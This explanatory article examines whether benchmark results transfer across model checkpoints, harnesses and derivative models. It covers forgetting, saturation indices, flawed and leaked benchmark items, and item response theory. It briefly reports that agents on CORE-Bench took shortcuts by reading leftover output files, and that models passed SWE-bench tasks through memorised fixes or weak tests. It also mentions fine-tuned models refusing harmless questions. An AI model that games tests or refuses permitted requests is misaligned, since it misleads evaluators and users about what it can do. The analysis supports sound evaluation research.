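# Whether Abilities Shown on a Benchmark Carry Over to Other Models, and How Forgetting Affects This

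## What a benchmark score says, and about which system

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models in areas including mathematics, science, programming and puzzle-solving. Buyers also consult the scores when they choose a product, and policymakers take them as a measure of what AI can now do.

Often, though, people want to rely on a different model from the one that was tested. The developer may have since released an update, or may sell a smaller, cheaper version, or another company may have trained the model further on legal documents. Whether the old score is still useful depends on exactly what produced it and what the untested model has in common with that.

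The usual way of reporting scores obscures both points. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems counts as having mathematical reasoning. Kearns collects reasons to keep the two apart even for a single model. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, the answer key may contain errors, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score considerably. Using the score to judge a second model also requires inferring that the result carries over to that model.

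### How a language model is made

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which are usually random when training starts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This simple task produces broad abilities because, as Kearns explains, internet text contains the results of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at reproducing those results.

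Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) list its usual forms in *CapTrack*, a study of what post-training damages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In preference optimisation, it learns from responses that people or other models have ranked. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is trained to make those that earn a high reward more likely. A company can then train the model further on medical or legal text to make it a specialist. Each stage ordinarily changes weights that earlier stages set, so later training can damage an earlier ability.

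Developers save a model's weights at various points during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. A product name can refer to more than one checkpoint. Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of users who do not know which model they are judging. In late November 2026, its web-development list had two entries for one Alibaba product, "Qwen 3.8 Max" and "Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902)", according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The number in the second name looks like a date. The entries' ratings, 1671 and 1673, were too close to separate, but Arena was right to list them separately because two sets of weights can differ in ways that one rating does not capture.

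TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one. If they were right, the scores published under the Llama 4 name belonged to a checkpoint that the public did not have.

### One model on one day, with two scores

A checkpoint needs software, called the harness, to send it the tasks, give it tools, control how much of the earlier exchange it can still see, and extract the answer from its output. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out what a model can do: the harness, the wording of the prompts, and the thinking budget, which is the amount of reasoning the model may produce before it answers.

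The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how much difference these conditions can make. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

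The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a conversation when it grows long (compaction), so the model can build on its earlier work.

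Those two figures also differ in thinking budget, since the 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". At the same setting, the gap between harnesses was 36 points at max (62.7% against 98.6%) and 45 points at high (54.8% against 99.9%). The budget mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but they did not rise steadily with it. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its result at the "low" setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The effect of one condition depends on the others, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct for the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows a single model as a string of connected points, one for each reasoning level.

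OpenAI had found the likely cause two months earlier, while investigating the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

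OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction. The foundation's co-founder, François Chollet, did not dismiss the method. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, but rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He grants that when each developer uses its own settings, comparisons between them become less even, but he finds this tolerable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

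Both of Astra's scores are valid. The higher one is more useful to someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's context features switched on, while the lower one is needed to compare it with a rival's model on equal terms. Comparisons mislead when they mix scores from different harnesses. TNW found that the most widely shared comparison, which it had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of about 55 points instead of 92.

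Occasionally, more than one model contributes to a score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, in which the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because they involved a fallback model.

### Three claims that people run together

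Readers tend to draw both narrow and broad claims from a result like Astra's. The narrowest is that a given checkpoint, in a given harness and with a given budget, got these items right. The published result is direct evidence for that claim, give or take some chance variation. TNW reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points.

The claim "This model can do it" goes further, because it predicts success on other tasks of the same kind under untested conditions. A failure is weak evidence against it. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public set, so its 7.8% score was weak evidence that it could not learn such games. A success is stronger evidence for the claim, subject to the doubts Kearns lists about leaked questions and altered wording, but it also depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness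 called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code, and Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize interprets those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A user whose software cannot run code cannot count on the same results.

How broad an ability a benchmark score shows is also open to dispute. ARC Prize declined to call Astra a general intelligence based on its 99.9% score, arguing that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and closed goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

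Finally, a benchmark score can support the claim that "AI can do it". A single success by any system is enough to establish this, and no later failure by another system overturns it. The claim is therefore useful to someone who wants to know whether machines can do a kind of task at all, such as a regulator deciding which dangers are real. But it doesn't identify which model can do the task, and it is no reason to expect that the next model can. Similarly, one athlete's marathon time shows that a human can run that fast, but not that the next runner will. Assuming that other models share the ability is especially tempting when a benchmark is saturated, because the best models all score close to the maximum and it looks as if any model could do the task.

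### How an untested model can relate to a tested one

Inferring that an untested model has an ability because a tested model does requires some link between the two. These links differ mainly in whether the untested model starts from the tested model's weights.

| The untested model | What it shares with the tested one | Can it have forgotten? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated checkpoint under the same name | Usually the weights as a starting point, and most of the data and method | Yes |
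| Successor trained largely afresh | Much of the data and method; few or no weights | Only through weights it did inherit |
| Fine-tuned derivative | The weights as a starting point; the later data are new | Yes |
| Compressed copy | The weights, in a rougher form | Not from compression alone, though it can lose accuracy |
| Distilled copy | The tested model's outputs, as training data; often no weights | Only through weights it did inherit |
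| Another developer's model | The purpose, and perhaps some public data and published methods | No |

A product's name does not show which row applies. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK calls GPT-6 Astra its predecessor, but that describes the product line and doesn't establish whether the new model was trained from the old weights. Announcements are usually no more specific. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could describe a model trained from scratch or one built on an older base. Unless the developer says more, an outsider has to treat the origin of a model's weights as unknown.

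Specialist versions such as "Astra for Law", which IBTimes UK says OpenAI has configured for lawyers, raise a similar difficulty. If "configured" means fixed instructions and extra tools around unchanged weights, then only the harness is new, and the original's abilities can still be brought out. If it means further training, Astra for Law is a derivative model, and the original's scores were obtained with different weights.

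A derivative model can keep its scores on familiar benchmarks while getting worse at something they don't test. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family that was post-trained on legal data. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 0.7%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A law firm with clients in several countries could have checked only the first two scores and bought the model without learning that it was less robust across languages than the original.

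Compression and distillation both produce a model that is cheaper to run. Engineers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits or removing weights that seem to contribute little. The result approximates the whole original, so its abilities should mostly resemble the original's, with some loss of accuracy. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of the first. The second model will lack any ability those outputs didn't cover unless it learned that ability elsewhere. Another developer's model isn't derived from the original. If it passes the same test, that may be because both companies aimed at the same abilities and used similar public text, which is reason to expect only some resemblance between the models.

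### Forgetting, and never having learned

Forgetting is the loss of performance on something a model could do before further training. On a single item, it means the model was right before that training and wrong after it; the reverse is a gain. Both terms apply only when one checkpoint was produced by further training the other. A successor trained from random weights may fail an item that its predecessor passed, but this is not forgetting. Either the successor never learned to do the item, or the test conditions did not bring out the ability.

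This difference affects how a user can find the cause of a failure. When a fine-tuned model fails, the user can run its parent model on the same items under the same conditions, and if the parent succeeds, that suggests the further training caused the failure. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause for a successor trained from scratch, because the explanation lies somewhere in the new model's own data, training method or size.

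Thede and colleagues use "forgetting" more broadly, for any systematic drift from the original model that harms what it can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, or how reliably it carries out instructions. On their definition, a model that starts refusing harmless questions after fine-tuning has forgotten something, even if it would still answer them correctly when pressed.

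## What a saturated benchmark still tells you

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score so close together that chance could explain the differences, and when they are also approaching the benchmark's ceiling, which in practice means the highest score observed so far. This is stricter than the common usage, in which a benchmark is saturated once scores are so high that running it again seems pointless. If the top models score alike but are still below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy to separate them, and a new kind of model may later pull ahead. The paper's slides (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that later ended.

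Scores on a saturated or stagnant benchmark don't show which of the top models is better. But saturation suggests that the best models can do most of the tasks, while a stagnant benchmark may consist largely of tasks that no model can do. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

Other researchers use a fixed accuracy threshold. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used, and counted a benchmark as saturated if any model had reached 80% accuracy. Twenty-seven met that threshold. The two definitions can classify the same benchmark differently. If the five best models score 99%, 95%, 91%, 87% and 83% on a large test, the test is saturated by the 80% threshold but still separates the models well.

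### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also propose a saturation index, S, which they calculate from a leaderboard. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The result is R, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

When the top five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance, S falls quickly towards 0. The paper calls saturation "high" when S is at least 0.7 and "very high" when S is at least 0.9.

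The standard error of a score s, written as a fraction, is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where n is the number of items. The standard error of the gap combines the standard errors of the two scores. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an effective size, by default the square root of n, so that 10,000 items count as 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the true sizes would have classified the largest ones as unsaturated almost regardless of the gap.

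Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%. With an effective size of 100, the standard error of the gap is √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 0.034. R is 0.02/0.034, or about 0.60, and S is about 0.70, which only just counts as high saturation. If the effective size is the full 10,000, the standard error is ten times smaller, R is about 6, and S is practically zero.

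| How the 10,000 items count | Effective size | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size ignored (n⁰) | 1 | 0.996 | Very high |
| Square root (n^0.5, the default) | 100 | 0.70 | High |
| In full (n¹) | 10,000 | about 0 | Very low |

The scores are the same in every row, so the label depends entirely on a choice made by whoever calculates it. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their 60 benchmarks, which they sort into five bins from very low to very high. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin when they switched from the square root of the size to the full size, and 23.3% did when they ignored size. Even using the top three models instead of the top five moved more than half of the benchmarks to a different bin.

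The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and the paper reports that most moves were to a neighbouring bin. The index therefore shows reasonably well which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but calling a particular benchmark "saturated" means little without also giving the effective size.

The index also doesn't fully match the written definition, because its formula has no separate term for the ceiling. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model always reaches it. If the best and fifth-best models scored 42% and 40% on the same 10,000 items, S would be about 0.92, well above the value for 95% and 93%, because chance variation is greatest for scores near the middle of the range. By the written definition, that benchmark might be stagnant rather than saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index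 can be high when scores are low, and that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice. Interpreting a high index therefore also requires looking at the scores.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high saturation in 15 and very high saturation in 14. Given how the index works, this means the leading models score close together on about half of the benchmarks, but does not necessarily mean they get nearly everything right.

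The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together. A plausible explanation is that developers keep working on a fixed target until their models converge, but the study can't establish the cause.

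Test-set size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower S for any given gap. The finding is still useful to benchmark designers, because a large test can separate models that a small one cannot.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but Akhtar and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because the groups differed in age. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference to saturation. They suggest that secrecy doesn't help much once developers know what kind of question to expect. This result is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

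### Solved by which models?

Akhtar and colleagues say in a footnote that saturation isn't always bad, because the task can be considered "solved" if the benchmark was valid, meaning it measured what it was supposed to measure. This is reasonable as a statement about what AI can do, if scores are near the true maximum.

The index describes only the five best entries on a leaderboard at one time, so it doesn't support a claim about models in general. The sixth entry may score much lower.

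Sometimes the ability has spread much further than the top five. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares models from India with the leading international ones. Sarvam AI's Sarvam-105B scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 90.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Both benchmarks are widely regarded as saturated, and on them the model looks as good as almost any other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, it scores 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. The high scores are good evidence that Sarvam-105B can solve the kind of problem in MATH-500, but not that it matches the leading models at anything else. We know it can solve those problems only because Sarvam AI ran the test.

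Even leading models rarely answer every question correctly on a benchmark considered solved. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding as saturated, but reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one question from GSM8K, an old set of school-level word problems. The question is something of a trick, and people get it wrong too. This failure hardly matters to most users, but it shows that a model can be far beyond the level of a test and still reliably miss a question in it.

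### Why later losses go unseen

Many charts of AI progress plot the best score to date, so the line can never fall. If one model scores 96% on an old mathematics test and its successor scores 91%, the line stays at 96%. The chart correctly shows what the best system has achieved, but it would look the same if every model released afterwards had scored lower.

Leaderboards can hide a decline in a similar way. The saturation index uses only the top five models' scores, so it leaves out the weaker successor when that model ranks lower. A benchmark can therefore remain saturated for years while some of the models people use score lower on it than their predecessors did.

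A decline is visible only if someone publishes the new model's score, and developers often don't publish scores on old tests. Deveci and Ataman found that once a model family does well on a benchmark, developers tend to report it less often for later models in the family, or drop it. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain reported the same pattern in a survey of four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max). They found no reported score for any of them on MMLU or MATH-500, or on HumanEval and MBPP, two older tests of writing short programs.

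Agarwal and Jain warn against drawing strong conclusions from these missing scores. A developer may leave out a test because of its cost, or because other results make better publicity, so a missing score doesn't imply a low one. All four models would probably do very well on MATH-500, but they are untested, and this prediction assumes that stronger models keep the abilities of weaker ones.

A developer that wants to show progress has reason to drop a test once its models score near the ceiling, since they have almost no room to improve. But a later model could still score much lower, so anyone looking for losses has the most reason to keep running the test just when developers stop reporting it. Total scores near the ceiling are a crude way to find small losses, and comparing the earlier and later models item by item works better.

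### Faulty items and leaked answers

The highest score a model can fairly earn may be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems taken from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems.

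OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details missing from the description. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, but the description never mentioned the function. Other problems had tests that were too broad and checked for features the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.

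These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't pass them without guessing unstated details, the highest score it can fairly earn is about 84%, not far above the best score of 80.9%. The true limit is uncertain, because OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, and the other 362 may also have flaws. But faulty problems could account for most of the gap between the best score and 100%, so that gap doesn't show that the best model lacked nearly a fifth of the abilities tested.

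Leaked answers raise scores. The original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, over up to 15 turns per problem, to find out what they remembered. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning, and those notes mentioned a feature that the tests required but the problem description left out.

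OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. The audit does not estimate how many points leakage adds, so it can't provide a corrected score. Leakage also complicates comparisons between models. If a developer removes the leaked repairs from its next model's training data, that model may fail problems its predecessor passed from memory. Its score would drop, making the model look worse at programming than its predecessor.

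Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score only 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, or weak tests may have accepted incomplete work. Either way, some of its passes are poor evidence of ability.

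Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst when the benchmark has known flaws, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. A developer or regulator who relies on an old high score should therefore check whether anyone has audited the benchmark's items since.

### What CORE-Bench showed after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual practice of retiring a saturated benchmark and building a harder one throws away useful evidence. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results. The agent receives the paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the output. After the best agents reached near-perfect accuracy, Nadgir and colleagues studied six other things: the validity of the tasks, performance in new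 fields, reliability, cost, the separate effects of model and harness, and the benefit to human researchers.

They began by reading the agents' logs. They found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 15 of the 45 tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could sometimes find the required number in a file left over from an earlier run, without reproducing anything. Many of these faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents never got far enough to run into them, so saturation made the benchmark easier to repair.

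The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. Of the leading agents, the best solved all 39 and several others solved 38, so the earlier high scores had not depended on the benchmark's faults. But with so few tasks, 38 out of 39 is an imprecise result, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.8% to 99.5%.

Nadgir and colleagues wrote 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, to see whether the ability extended to other fields. Twelve agents, all OpenAI models in OpenAI's own harness, scored between 84.2% and 100%. This is encouraging evidence that the ability carries over to new subject matter, but the form of the task stayed the same and the test included no other developer's models. The test is also too small to show whether a newer model has lost some of the ability. GPT-5.2 solved all 19 tasks and the later GPT-5.3-Codex solved 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

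The clearest lesson for anyone choosing a model is that even on a saturated benchmark, a leading model can fail about half the tasks if it runs in the wrong harness, the software that the paper calls the scaffold. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% on the repaired benchmark in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but only 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so that harness can work well with another model.

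Runs with equal scores also differed in which tasks they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one harness. Some of this is probably luck, because a model that attempts a task several times is more likely to pass at least once. But the logs also showed that the harness changed how models worked. Agents in Codex CLI found the cause of an error and fixed it directly far more often than those in CORE-Agent did. Agents that made direct fixes succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it.

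Agents with the same accuracy differed in cost too. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort matched the 97.4% of GPT-5.4 at high effort at roughly 60% lower cost. In repeated runs of five agents, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, but none could judge its own work. They passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Accuracy alone would not have shown that users couldn't rely on these agents to flag their own mistakes.

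Finally, the researchers tested whether agents help people. Five participants tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, working alone or with GPT-5.4 by random assignment. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. But there were few participants, all had experience with this kind of work, and the study measured speed without checking the answers against a verified solution. The result supports the claim that the benchmark reflects a useful ability, at least for people like these.

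### Estimating capability from transcripts

Two models that both answer a question correctly get the same score, even if one went straight to the answer and the other made mistakes along the way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from the research programme LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, examines whether transcripts of correct answers can show how capable a model is on harder tasks.

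The researchers simulated saturation using past releases. They grouped models by half-year and used each group to make predictions about the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all got it right. They then tried to predict each newer model's capability on the remaining, harder items using only its correct transcripts on saturated items. They estimated that capability with item response theory, a statistical method that calculates item difficulty and model ability together.

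The main experiment covered 16 newer models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The best method was pairwise judging, in which another language model judges which of two transcripts shows more capability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Because the errors are squared, this means its typical error was about 2.3 times smaller. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of an answer or scoring each transcript on its own, did not reliably beat the baseline overall.

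However, the baseline was easy to beat. Every model had a perfect score on the saturated items, so the baseline gave each newer model the average capability of the older ones, even though newer models tend to be stronger. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a tougher comparison. The advantage of pairwise judging was also statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and use tools. In science and mathematics, it had the lowest error of any method, but the improvement over the baseline could have been due to chance.

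Removing the model's reasoning from the transcripts raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, with similar proportional increases in science and cybersecurity. Developers of commercial models usually hide that reasoning. Even so, in a separate coding test with all reasoning removed, pairwise judging beat the baseline for each of six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. An outside tester could therefore learn something from an old coding benchmark without full transcripts. The result would estimate performance on harder tasks, but it would not show whether the new model had lost abilities, because the method discards every item that model gets wrong.

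The method failed badly on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and first became widely available in early 2025. When the researchers tried to predict the mathematical ability of five of these models from transcripts of older models, the mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. The judge underestimated all five. Hiding the extra reasoning roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts was at most part of the problem. The relationship between a model's working and its ability had changed, and a judge calibrated on the older models could not account for that.

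## Whether passing a harder test implies passing an easier one

A developer who drops an old test usually assumes that abilities accumulate. On this assumption, a model that does well on a hard mathematics benchmark would also do well on an easier one, so rerunning the easier one seems a waste of money. People reason about students in the same way, and universities don't ask applicants for physics doctorates to take a school arithmetic test.

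Passing a harder test more plausibly implies passing an easier one when the harder task includes the easier one as a step. A model that solves competition math problems has to do arithmetic, so it would be surprising if it could no longer add. In other cases, "harder" means only that models score lower. Repairing a large program is harder in that sense than translating a sentence into Welsh, but a model can do it without knowing any Welsh.

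### The strict form and the probabilistic form

In its strictest form, the assumption describes a Guttman scale, on which items have a single order of difficulty and anyone who passes one item also passes every easier one. Someone who scores 7 out of 10 has therefore passed the seven easiest items. On such a scale, a new model that outscores an old one has passed every item the old one passed and at least one more.

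A language model that passes a harder test won't necessarily pass an easier one. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, regularly fails one school-level question in GSM8K, even though it solves far harder problems.

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, replaces certainty with probability. It is the simplest form of item response theory, and gives the chance that a test-taker passes an item as

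P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95.3% at three units. A more able model has a better chance on every item, and every model has a better chance on an easier item than on a harder one, but passing a harder item doesn't guarantee passing an easier one.

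This gives some support for dropping old tests. Suppose a model scores 80% on a hard test whose items are all equally difficult. Its ability is then about 1.4 units above their difficulty. If the items on an older test are three units easier, the formula predicts a score of 98.8%. A developer could reasonably skip the older test if both tests measure the same ability.

But a high expected score doesn't mean that the new model passes everything the old one did. Take a benchmark of 500 equally difficult items. An old model with an ability 3 units above the difficulty passes 95.3% of them, or about 476. A new model 4 units above passes 98.2%, or about 491. If the two models' results on each item are independent, the expected numbers are:

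- items lost (old model right, new model wrong): 500 × 0.953 × 0.018 = 8.6, or about 9
- items gained (old model wrong, new model right): 500 × 0.047 × 0.982 = 23.1, or about 23

The new model is more likely than the old one to pass each item, but it still fails about nine items that the old model passed. If the items formed a Guttman scale, which would require them to differ in difficulty, the same two totals would mean that the new model passed every item the old one did and about 15 more.

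Treating the two models' results as independent is a simplification, because models trained on similar text tend to fail the same questions. This overlap would reduce both the losses and the gains. Still, the example shows that a few losses are not a sign of damage. By the same calculation, the old model run twice would fail about 23 items on the second run that it passed on the first. Separating real damage from chance therefore requires a statistical test.

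The Rasch model also has a property that makes it convenient for ranking models but unhelpful for finding lost abilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists this property, the "sufficiency of sum scores", among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. Once you know how many items a test-taker passed, knowing which ones adds no information about its ability. Two models with the same total therefore get the same estimate, even if one fails only geometry questions and the other fails questions across many topics.

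### Whether leaders on one test lead on others

Both forms of the assumption imply that every model can be placed on a single scale of ability. If that is roughly right, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others, even on different subjects.

They mostly do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

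If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on a coding test will also score higher on a mathematics test about three times in four. With a correlation of 0.79, this happens about four times in five. This is much better than guessing, but someone choosing between two models based on a test in another field would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

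Even those odds are probably too optimistic for the choice most users face. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. Its data on one measure run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and any sensible benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Such pairs raise the correlation, but users in 2026 are choosing between recent models, and benchmarks disagree more often about those. Some of the correlations also rest on as few as five models.

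### How much of the variation one factor explains

Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. The corresponding dimension in benchmark scores is called the general factor. Researchers often measure its strength with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. This sum is called the first component. If it accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model is almost as informative as the full table of scores.

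Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 19 models that each had scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical in people. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in it.

Time also inflates this figure, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer removed this trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then explained 77% of the remaining variation. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark therefore tend to score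 above it on the others, which is stronger evidence for a general factor than the original 90%.

The weakest of the ten remaining correlations was 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, so this pair comes closest to testing whether success on a hard test implies success on an easy one. The correlation may be low partly because of saturation, since when models all score near the top of GSM8K, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

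Other analyses have found a smaller share:

| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | The same | 77% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Krakauer reports | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards; models with at least 8 scores | About half |

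The percentages are not directly comparable, because using few benchmarks inflates the share of variation that the first component explains. With five benchmarks, it must explain at least 20% even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance could produce, and in 5% of the shuffles the first component explained about 40% or more. The observed 90% is far above that, so the general factor is real in these data. How dominant it is depends on the tests and models in the analysis.

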